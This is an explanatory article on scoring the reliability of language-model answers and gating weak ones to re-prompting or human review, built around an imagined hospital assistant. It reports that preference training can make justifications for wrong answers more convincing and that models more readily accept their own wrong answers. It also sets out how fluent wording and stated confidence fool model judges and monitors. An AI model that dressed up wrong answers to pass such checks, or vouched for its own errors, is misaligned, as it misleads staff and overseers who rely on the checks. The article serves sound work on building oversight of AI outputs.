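# Scoring the reliability of AI answers and routing weak ones to re-prompting or human review

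## What a trust score decides

A trust score estimates how likely an AI system's answer is to be correct and supported by its sources. A gate is a rule that uses the score to decide whether to release the answer to the person who asked, re-prompt the model (ask again under tighter conditions), or send the case to a human reviewer. Engineers worked out the basic theory decades ago for machines that recognised patterns such as printed characters. It has new uses now that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, answer questions at work in prose that reads much the same whether the content is right or wrong.

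An imaginary hospital group has an AI assistant that answers staff questions from its internal protocols, some of which only certain staff may see. The assistant gives 1,000 answers a day, of which 850 are right and 150 are wrong. All figures about the group are assumptions for illustration.

Releasing all 1,000 answers puts 150 unmarked wrong ones in front of nurses and doctors every day. Some will be harmless, such as an old extension number for the pharmacy, but others will concern a dose. Reviewing all 1,000 removes much of the danger but also most of the benefit. At four minutes each, the reviews take about 67 hours a day, more than eight full-time staff, and 850 of them should end with no change. The nurse who asked has to wait, and reviewers make mistakes too. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes the same problem for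 AI agents generally, where an agent without a gate either acts on its errors or works no faster than its reviewers.

So the hospital needs a way to find the 150, and a system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical-audit cases, in which the system reads a patient's record and answers a question about the care. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a combined accuracy of 76%, people needed to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 needed almost ten fewer reviews per hundred cases because its errors were easier to identify from its confidence. The comparison depends on an assumed success rate for the reviewers, and 76% is a modest target, only slightly above the systems' accuracy without review.

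### Correctness and grounding

An answer is correct if its claims are true, which in the hospital means that they agree with the current protocol. It is grounded to the degree that its sources support those claims. Correct answers are often well grounded, but an answer can have either property without the other.

Suppose a nurse asks how soon after admission a pharmacist must check a patient's medicines. The assistant replies "within 24 hours" and cites the discharge protocol. The answer is correct, because the hospital's rule is 24 hours, but the citation doesn't support it, because that protocol covers only patients going home. The model may have learned the number from other hospitals' documents during training. If so, it would have given the same answer even if this hospital's rule were 12 hours.

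Suppose another nurse asks how long a patient must stay in isolation after a stomach infection clears. The assistant replies "48 hours" and quotes the isolation protocol word for word. The source fully supports the answer, but the answer is false because the hospital replaced that version of the protocol last month with one that requires 72 hours.

Comparing each answer with the passage it cites would catch only the pharmacist answer, while comparing it with a list of known correct replies would catch only the isolation answer. Chatrath and colleagues therefore allow success in each workflow to be defined as meeting several conditions at once. One of their audit questions asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system has to establish the patient's baseline creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), find the time of the scan,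 apply the clinical standard to the later readings and cite the evidence. An evaluator can then require both a correct verdict and no disqualifying fault in how the system reached it.

The hospital's figure of 850 counts correctness alone. A hospital that also demanded grounding would start from a lower number.

### Four measures of a score and its gate

Coverage is the share of all answers that the gate releases without review. The released error rate is the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose the hospital's gate releases 810 of the day's 1,000 answers, and 45 of the released answers are wrong. Coverage is 81%, and the released error rate is 45 ÷ 810, or 5.6%. The 190 answers that the gate holds back include the other 105 wrong ones, so more than half of them are wrong. Dividing the 45 errors by all 1,000 answers would give 4.5%, which understates the chance that a released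 answer is wrong when a nurse reads it.

A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate among released answers by releasing fewer of them. The best method Alves and Vermeersch tested could release 85.5% of answers when 90% of the released answers had to be correct. That share fell to 62.1% when 95% had to be correct, and to 38.2% when 97% did.

Those figures describe the gate. The score behind it has two properties of its own:

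- Calibration is agreement between scores and outcomes: of the answers scored 0.8, about 80% are right.
- Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing.

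Calibration alone does not help a gate separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the hospital gives every answer a score of 0.85, and 85% of the answers are right. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold below 0.85 releases everything and a threshold above it releases nothing, and both of those policies have already failed. Releasing a random half of the answers does not help either, because about 75 of those 500 answers would be wrong, which is still 15%.

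A score that gives 0.94 to the 810 answers above and 0.45 to the 190 is as well calibrated as the constant score, up to rounding, because 765 of the 810 and 85 of the 190 are right. Its AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for the constant score.

The Brier score puts the difference in one number. It is the mean squared gap between score and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Murphy's decomposition, which Alves and Vermeersch use, splits it into parts:

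Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error is miscalibration. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each score group differs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of correct answers, and for the hospital it is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The constant score has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.1275. The two-level score also has almost no reliability error, but its resolution is about 0.038, which lowers its Brier score to about 0.09.

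Real scores can fail in the same way as the constant score. Alves and Vermeersch used several methods to score answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. The model got 81% of the answers right. Calibration error here is the average gap between the score and the observed accuracy.

| How the score arises | Calibration error | AUC | Coverage when 95% of released answers must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
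| A small classifier reads the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Average log-probability the model gave to the answer's tokens (word pieces) | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| The same model judges the answer in a separate call | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| The model states a number along with its answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

The worst-calibrated score in the table supports by far the most coverage. A simple rescaling cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the order of the answers. A rescaling that preserves the order cannot fix poor ranking.

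The experiment used only one small model, and about 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a dataset where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question. The gap between these methods may be quite different for a larger model. But the separation between calibration and discrimination follows from arithmetic, so it does not depend on which model supplied the answers.

A model can also estimate its overall success rate accurately and still misjudge which questions it can solve. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it themselves or hand it to a stronger system. One version of a small model, working on mathematics, chose to solve 82.4% of the questions itself, close to the 81.8% it could actually solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right,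 fewer than the 81.8% it would have got right by never handing a question over.

### How a check changes the score

Before anyone examines a particular answer, the best available estimate is the base rate, 0.85 for the hospital. Checks then move the estimate up or down. The rule is Bayes' theorem written in odds, where odds means the number of right answers for each wrong one:

**odds of being right after a passed check = odds before × (pass rate of right answers ÷ pass rate of wrong answers)**

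The hospital's odds start at 850 right answers to 150 wrong ones, or 17 to 3. If a check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a pass multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 30 = 3, raising them to 17 to 1. The probability that a passed answer is right is therefore 17 ÷ (17 + 1), or about 94%. Counting gives the same result. The check passes 765 of the 850 right answers and 45 of the 150 wrong ones, and 765 ÷ 810 is about 94%.

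For an answer that fails, the same rule works with fail rates. The check fails 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a ratio of one seventh, so the odds that the answer is right drop to 17 to 21, or about 45%. The pass and fail calculations give the two scores used above for the 810 answers that passed and the 190 that failed. An answer that fails this check is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

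A check's value depends mostly on how few wrong answers it passes. If the hospital improved the check so that it passed 99% of right answers instead of 90%, the chance that a passed answer is right would rise from 94.4% to 94.9%. If the check still passed 90% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones, that chance would rise to 98.1%. A check that passes 90% of both right and wrong answers has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the score. The hospital can learn these rates only by running the check on answers that someone has already graded.

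### From the reject option to language models

The idea that a machine can decline to answer goes back at least to Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best possible rule for rejecting uncertain cases in pattern recognition and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates the rule in modern terms. The system abstains whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss assigned to rejecting, so these losses set the threshold. A score only needs to place each case on the correct side of that threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a yes-or-no example with a threshold of 0.8, where true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

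Declining to answer was worth studying because it often does less harm than a wrong answer. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering further medical tests and transferring a caller from an automated telephone system to a human agent. The second example is already a form of routing to human review.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its present vocabulary. They adopted the name selective classification and defined coverage as the expected share of cases accepted and risk as the average loss on those cases. For simple right-or-wrong answers, risk is the error rate among accepted answers. They then asked how far a system could reduce risk by accepting fewer cases, and whether it could guarantee zero errors while still accepting some. If there are finitely many candidate rules and one is perfect, the system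 can do this by accepting a case only when every rule that fits the training data agrees on it. With infinitely many candidate rules there is no general guarantee. Even for linear classifiers, they found a distribution of cases on which the system would have to reject everything. That is a theoretical worst case, but anyone who requires zero errors from a gate should expect low coverage.

Chow's rule requires someone to assign a loss to rejecting an answer, and a hospital may struggle to measure a delayed answer and a wrong dose in the same units. One alternative is to fix the highest acceptable error rate and maximise coverage, and another is to fix the coverage and minimise errors. Franc and colleagues proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule: rank the cases by expected loss, accept those below a threshold, and if necessary pick at random among those exactly on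 it. A score that ranks the cases correctly is therefore enough to build the best gate, given a suitable threshold, which is the theoretical reason to care about discrimination first.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the method to neural networks, by then dominant in image recognition. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the system rejects as many cases as it must to meet that rate with high probability. In a parallel line of research, called learning to defer, the system hands the rejected cases to a person.

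Cleanlab's commercial *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* gives an answer from any model a score between 0 and 1. For low scores, its documentation suggests human review, a disclaimer, a fallback answer, or a request for a prompt with more context. In one of the documentation's examples, a model adds two eight-digit numbers and is off by 100, and the answer scores 0.245, while 100 + 300 = 400 scores 0.938. The vendor picked these examples, so they are weak evidence that the score separates right answers from wrong ones. An independent result supports the documentation's advice to choose a separate threshold for each application. When Alves and Vermeersch moved their classifier to six datasets it had not trained on and kept the threshold at 0.5, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%.

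## Why fluent writing and stated confidence should not raise the score

By the odds rule above, a feature of an answer should raise its score only if right answers have that feature more often than wrong ones. Fluency is weak evidence that an answer is right, since most wrong answers are fluent too. Yet fluency and several other features that readers take for signs of quality can affect a score without anyone intending it.

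### How surface signals get in

If the hospital fits its score to staff ratings, the score will pick up whatever pleased the staff. If a second language model grades the answers (an arrangement known as LLM-as-a-judge), that model's preferences go straight into the score. Developers also train most assistants on human or model approval, which spreads the approved features to wrong answers as well as right ones. The main signals to look for are:

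- Fluency and tidy formatting, which people and model judges can both mistake for quality, and which training on approval makes universal.
- Length. Some model judges prefer the longer of two answers even when the extra words add nothing.
- Specific detail. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes judges that favour richer answers when the extra detail is unnecessary. In a network control room, such a judge might prefer a long, vague troubleshooting guide to the one command that fixes the fault.
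- The number of citations, which a rater can count without opening any of them.
- A confident tone, which makes people more willing to accept an answer.
- The model's own stated percentage. A designer may feed it into the score on purpose, or may simply leave it in the text that the judge reads.

### What explanations and citations do to readers

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked whether a model's written justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, a property they call error verifiability. Raters judge answers with and without the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. They then calculate the raters' accuracy with the justification in each group and average the four results. At the hospital,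 someone who accepted every answer would be right 85% of the time but would score 0.5 on this measure, which is no better than guessing.

In one study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to 40 competition-style maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each student made eight judgments in each condition, so the gap is about four judgments out of 152. This difference is too small to show that justifications made the students less accurate, but there is no sign that they helped.

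Zhu and colleagues also followed two small open models through their training, this time with language models as the raters. On grade-school maths, they looked at wrong answers from one model, Tulu3.1-8B, that raters had accepted when they saw only the answer. When they also saw the justification, raters caught 71.7% of these before preference training, the stage that teaches a model to write responses people prefer, and 60.2% after it. The researchers suggest that preference training had made the justifications for wrong answers look more convincing, though they didn't isolate fluency as the cause. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower verifiability, and the loss was again mostly on wrong answers. A hospital that upgrades its assistant may therefore get fewer errors but find the remaining ones harder to spot by reading.

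Stated confidence also affects whether readers accept an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people online each read six answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with step-by-step reasoning, which contained a planted error half of the time and ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt two thirds of the time. Participants accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% with the doubtful one. They accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. Replacing the doubtful sentence with the confident one therefore raised acceptance by 12 points, while an error in the reasoning lowered it by only eight.

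The questions were easy and the sample was small, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a hospital ward. In the Miami example, the answer was correct even when the reasoning put the city in California. The study is therefore better evidence of what persuades people than of how often they accept wrong answers.

Citations have a similar effect. Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one or five, and for some the links were random, taken from other people's questions. Mean trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones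 reduced that gain by 0.27, so people still trusted an answer with an irrelevant link slightly more than an answer with none.

Participants checked the links on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and checking meant only hovering the mouse over a link to see its address. When they checked a random link, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations. The differences in trust were less than half a point on a ten-point scale, but a score that counts citations without opening them would build in the same mistake of trusting unchecked links.

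People can give higher trust ratings to a system that hides its doubtful claims. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, showed 148 people AI-written biographies in which annotators had identified the false statements. Removing those statements or making them vague led to more trust than highlighting them. Some of the extra trust was deserved, since the edited text contained fewer errors. But highlighting showed readers exactly which parts to doubt, and they trusted the system less for it. If the hospital tuned its assistant on ratings like these, it would push the assistant to hide doubtful claims from the nurse.

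### Model judges and models' own confidence

Replacing human raters with a model doesn't remove the problem. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, asked five models to judge pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points, so the correct verdict was a tie. Soumik measured bias as the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

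To test whether formatting deserves some credit for making an answer easier to use, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Length had no consistent effect. Llama and both Gemini models leaned towards padded answers, Claude leaned slightly towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral, so a fixed penalty for length would correct some judges' scores and distort others.

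One independent researcher did this work using synthetic pairs, and newer judges may behave differently. The results varied between models, which is a good reason for designers to measure the judge they use.

A model's stated confidence also hardly varies, so it is of little use for ranking answers by reliability. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) compared 11,000 reviews that five models wrote of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences with the human reviews. Reviewers at these conferences grade their own confidence from 1 to 5. People chose 1 or 2 in about 9% of reviews. No model used either grade in more than 0.2% of its reviews, and DeepSeek-V3 rated its confidence 4 about 99% of the time.

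The grades also depended on how the researchers worded the request. The Qwen model gave itself the top grade in 35% of reviews under one prompt and 77% under another. A peer review has no answer key, so the study cannot show that lower grades would have been more accurate. But if a hospital set its threshold using one prompt, a small edit to that prompt could move a large share of answers across the threshold.

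### When confidence and explanations help

Stated confidence did slightly better than chance in the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, but not well enough to run a gate. Suppose the hospital's assistant claims at least 90% confidence on 800 of its 850 right answers and on 135 of its 150 wrong ones. Of these 935 confident answers, 85.6% are right, barely above the base rate of 85%. Of the other 65, 50 are right, or 77%.

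Almost every answer claims confidence, so an admission of doubt carries more information. If the hospital's own graded answers show this pattern, it can lower the score for stated doubt and give no credit for stated confidence. It would have to measure the pattern again whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

The case for letting explanations raise the score is stronger. Zhu and colleagues also had three models rate answers to their 40 maths problems. When the models had to judge immediately from the answer alone, they were right 55.0% of the time. Adding the explanation raised that to 84.8%, and letting them reason first without the explanation raised it to 85.0%. With both, they were right 90.8% of the time, so the explanation still added about six points when the models reasoned first. The students, who had passed a maths test to take part, were already accurate without the explanation.

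An explanation's content matters more than its style. Zhu and colleagues rewrote justifications in professional, structured and simplified styles. This lowered verifiability for every model on the grade-school problems and brought no consistent gain elsewhere. Rewording the least confident answers to sound unsure usually raised verifiability by less than 0.02. Two other rewrites worked because they added new information. On maths, comparing the justification with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out disagreements raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, marking the claims that a stronger model judged false raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

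Participants in the study by Sun and colleagues similarly asked for separate steps that they could check one at a time. A good explanation should therefore be part of the checking process, but it shouldn't raise the score until someone has checked it. If the assistant quotes a sentence from the isolation protocol, a reviewer or a program can search the protocol for that sentence. The score should rise if the sentence is there and fall if it isn't.

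### The rewriting test

A designer can find out whether a score responds to prose. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose expected score stays the same when a rewrite leaves the facts and logic of an answer alone:

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

Here x is the original answer, T(x) is the rewritten one, s is the score and E is the average over many answers. The hospital could turn this into a test in five steps:

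1. Take 100 right and 100 wrong answers that staff have already graded.
2. Rewrite each answer twice, once in plainer prose and once in glossier prose, keeping every claim, number and citation.
3. List the claims in each version, and discard any version where the rewrite added, dropped or softened one.
4. Score every version with the full system. Score the originals twice, to see how much the score moves when nothing has changed.
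5. In both versions of each right answer, change one fact, leave every other word as it was, and score them again.

For the isolation question, the plain version might be "Isolate the patient for 72 hours after the infection clears." The glossy version might be "The patient should certainly remain in isolation for a full 72 hours once the infection has cleared." Step 5 changes 72 to 48 in both. A rewrite that added "in line with national guidance" would fail step 3 because it adds a claim that may be false.

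The hospital should test citations separately. One of the rewrites in *Inside the Unfair Judge* inserts a plausible academic-style reference, which counts as surface framing when a judge scores general quality. A trust score also covers grounding, so a citation that supports the claim should raise it. The hospital should therefore insert a reference that does not support the claim and confirm that the score doesn't rise.

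Step 5 is necessary because a score that doesn't depend on the answer at all can pass the first four steps. The constant score of 0.85 from the previous section would stay the same not only when the prose changed but also when 72 became 48.

The table gives invented average scores for the same correct answers, scored in two ways. Score A comes from a model that reads the answer and rates it, and Score B comes from a system that looks up the claim. The gate releases any answer that scores 0.80 or above.

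| Version of the answer | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain prose | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Correct, glossy prose | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| One wrong fact, plain prose | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| One wrong fact, glossy prose | 0.86 | 0.44 |

Score A fails the test because fluent, confident wording raises it by about 0.15, while a wrong fact lowers it by only 0.02 or 0.03. At these averages, the gate would hold back the plainly worded correct answer and release the fluent, confident wrong one. Score B passes because the same wording changes it by at most 0.02, while a wrong fact lowers it by almost half a point.

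The average shift can be zero even when gloss moves many answers across the threshold, for example if it raises half of the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. The hospital should therefore also count the crossings, separately for right and wrong answers, and set its limits before it runs the test. It might allow an average shift of 0.02 from gloss, allow at most two of the 100 wrong answers to cross into release, and require a planted error to bring at least 70 of the 100 right answers below the threshold. These limits are illustrations, and the sample is small. Even if none of the 100 wrong answers crossed, the true crossing rate for wrong answers could be as high as about 3%. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the assistant's own errors.

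If a score fails because polished writing or stated confidence changes it, the hospital can remove stated percentages and convert every answer to the same plain format before scoring. That may be enough to pass the first half of the test, but it is unlikely to help with the second. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, restyling alone did little to help raters catch errors. Catching a change from 72 to 48 requires working the question out again or going back to the protocol.

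## Solving the question again without showing the first answer

In a blind re-solve, a model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. If the assistant told a nurse "48 hours", the hospital can ask a model the same question five more times and count how many replies match. Polished wording in the first answer cannot affect the count, because no model reads it.

Having a model read and judge an answer costs less than having it solve the question again, but models are more likely to accept their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers and how convincing each error was, the study found that models had consistently higher odds of accepting wrong answers they had produced themselves.

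Solving a problem repeatedly also tends to work better than having the model grade its own answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), one model wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem in seven test sets. Choosing the most common answer was 0.8 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than relying on the model's own scores in five sets, equally accurate in one, and 0.1 points less accurate in the other.

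### The procedure

1. Restate the question so that it stands alone. A nurse might write "and for children?", which makes sense only after the earlier exchange, and that exchange contains the first answer. The restated version is "How long must a child stay in isolation after a stomach infection clears?" It keeps every detail that affects the answer and leaves out any hint of what the assistant said.
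2. Draw several fresh attempts. Each starts in a new conversation, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, so that the attempts can differ.
3. Group the answers by meaning. "72 hours" and "three days" belong together. The usual test is that each answer must imply the other. "72 hours and a negative test" implies "72 hours", but the reverse does not hold, so those two go into separate groups.
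4. Compute the agreement, which is the share of fresh attempts that fall in the same group as the first answer.

Each attempt must run without access to the others. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some language models reach confident agreement on false claims when they exchange views. The models in that study were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

Each attempt should also have its own random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that one model's errors on different questions were correlated when every question in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples, but not when the draws were independent. If the hospital reused one seed while measuring its pass rates, they would look more certain than they are.

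### Turning agreement into a number

Self-consistency, the simplest method, samples one model several times and takes the most common answer. The share of attempts that gave that answer is used as a confidence score.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the attempts scatter. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find what they call confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary. They presented these as only a subset of the false statements that models make. The version that needs nothing except the answers themselves is:

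**H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ**

Here pᵢ is the share of attempts in group i, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose five attempts at the isolation question give "72 hours", "three days", "72 hours", "48 hours" and "24 hours". The groups hold three, one and one, so:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95

H would be 0 if all five answers matched and ln 5, or 1.61, if all five were different. If both answers outside the majority had been 48 hours, H would be 0.67.

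Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question, and its calculation doesn't include the answer the assistant first gave the nurse. If the first answer was 48 hours and all five later attempts gave 72 hours, the entropy would be 0 even though no attempt matched the first answer. A gate therefore has to use the agreement from step 4, and entropy can only supplement it.

Five attempts can also miss answers that the model would sometimes give. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the count-based formula underestimates entropy on average at typical sample sizes. One correction they consider comes from statistical work on unseen species. It multiplies the number of groups by n ÷ (n − f), where n is the number of attempts and f is the number of groups with a single member. In the example, this gives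 3 × 5 ÷ (5 − 2) = 5, an estimate of about five meanings in all, compared with the three observed.

### The hospital's 1,000 answers

Suppose the hospital generates five fresh attempts at each question and passes the original answer if at least four of them match it. If this check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the illustrative rates from the odds-rule example, then 810 answers pass, 45 of them wrong, and 190 fail, 105 of them wrong.

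With 5,000 extra model calls a day, the check cuts the number of unmarked wrong answers from 150 to 45. It also fails 85 right answers, perhaps because the questions were ambiguous and the attempts were based on different interpretations, so the hospital should treat a failure as a reason to look further.

If the same check were run again on the 810, most of the 45 would probably pass again, because they passed the first time through the model's tendency to repeat them. Applying the 30% pass rate a second time, which gives 13 or 14, would therefore probably underestimate how many remain. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a related method, in which several copies of a model vote on a reply that they can see. In one test, where a chatbot had to keep a password secret, they predicted that 2.2%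 of approved replies would be bad if all bad replies were equally likely to pass, and 4.2% if each had its own pass rate. The observed rate was 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 4.5%, which excludes the simpler prediction. The simpler prediction was accurate in their other test, on a maths problem, so the size of the error depends on how much the bad answers differ in their chance of passing.

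### Choosing how to draw the attempts

More attempts help only up to a point. In Liu's tests, the accuracy of one model's most common answer levelled off at about eight attempts. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula that helps to explain why. If each of N attempts is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two attempts, the share of right attempts has this variance:

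**p(1 − p) ÷ N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

If the attempts are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, but with any fixed positive correlation it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. Liu measured a correlation of 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model. At that value, eight attempts give the same variance as about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more attempts can never raise that figure above 1.5.

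Each attempt costs money and takes time. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the computing overhead of semantic entropy at 5 to 10 times. The hospital could save much of this by starting with two attempts and requesting more only if they disagree. Liu tried a similar shortcut with a panel of four models, asking two about every problem and using all four only when those two disagreed. On 500 maths problems, this was as accurate as always asking all four and averaged 2.2 calls per problem.

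Using another model catches some errors that the first model repeats. Liu's correlation fell to 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a wider gap, from 0.80 between repeated attempts by one model to 0.42 between models of similar accuracy. *PROVE* (2026) tested checks on answers to medical image questions and found an AUC of 0.821 when another model did the checking and 0.726 when models checked their own answers. GPT-5.4 did all the cross-model checks and still reached 0.801 on its own answers, so part of the gain probably came from having a stronger checker. Using a second model would also send the nurse's question, and perhaps the protocol text, to a second supplier. If the second model is weaker than the first, it will disagree with many right answers.

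Rewording the question catches errors that depend on a particular word. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes cases where the model knows the right answer but a keyword leads it to a competing association. For example, "stomach bug" might lead to advice for parents, while "infectious gastroenteritis" would lead to ward rules. Changing the keywords was particularly effective at finding such errors, at least in a small Llama model. When the model's knowledge is wrong, it can give the same confident answer to every wording, and the paper recommends outside evidence instead. Rewording can also change the question by accident. "After symptoms stop" and "after the infection clears" may have different answers, and the hospital would then record a disagreement that isn't evidence of an error in the first answer.

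The hospital must also decide whether the fresh attempts reuse the passages the assistant retrieved or run a new search. Reusing them takes less computation and catches misreading, such as taking the adult rule for the children's rule, but it can't catch a bad search. If the assistant retrieved last month's isolation protocol, every attempt that reads it correctly will give the same outdated answer of 48 hours. A new search may find the current version, especially with a reworded query, but it adds delay and can return worse passages, which would cause some right answers to fail the check. It also won't help if the old protocol is still in the index and ranks first. A reasonable compromise is to reuse the passages for most attempts, run a new search for one or two, and record the two kinds separately.

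### Errors the model repeats every time

A model that has learned something false can repeat it in every attempt. A safety gate based on semantic entropy, which *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes as readily usable in clinical workflows, would give these errors its highest reliability score and let them through. In one small model tested in *OSCAR* (2026), parallel attempts showed no disagreement on 15.5% of errors on trivia questions, 20.0% of errors on questions that combine several facts, and 9.0% of errors in a dataset of answers written from supplied documents.

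Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in the most detail in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the model's most likely answer to each question and kept the wrong ones. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples with moderate randomness. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. The questions came from two short-answer sets, one on trivia and one on school science.

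Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent. Switching to a larger model would therefore mostly remove errors that could have been caught by asking the question repeatedly.

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of error detector on answers from four models. They built one test set in which all the wrong answers were inconsistent errors and another in which all were self-consistent errors. The two test sets had equal numbers of wrong answers and the same number of right answers. They trained the classifiers on one of two question sets and tested them on the other. The table gives the range of AUC across the four models and both question sets.

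| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy over 10 samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's internal state | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

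Semantic entropy fell to chance level or below. This is largely because the researchers had selected errors that never varied, while right answers sometimes do. The drop in the other detectors is more informative because it does not follow from that selection in the same way. It suggests that the model's signals, including its internal state, are often similar for repeated errors and right answers.

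A second model helped because it seldom repeated the first model's consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this in their cross-model probe. They feed the question and the first answer to a second model and train a small classifier to predict from that model's internal state whether the answer is right. The final score is a weighted average of this classifier's output and that of the one on the original model, with the weight chosen on separate validation data.

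The second model's size mattered more than its family in a test on science answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The original classifier had an AUC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.836 if the model came from the same family and 0.845 if it came from another. Adding a model of about 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 for the same family and 0.879 for another.

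The probe needs only one pass through the second model, so it takes much less compute than generating more attempts. But the second model reads the first answer, so this is not a blind re-solve. The probe also needs graded answers for training and access to a model's internal state, which commercial suppliers often do not provide. A hospital without that access can still ask a second model the question and compare the two answers.

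### Errors that different models share

The 9.6% overlap is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of models. Tan and colleagues also counted an overlap only when the second model made the same error consistently, so a single attempt by that model would match the error more often. Larger studies have found that models share many of their errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for the hospital, which would want an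 accurate second model.

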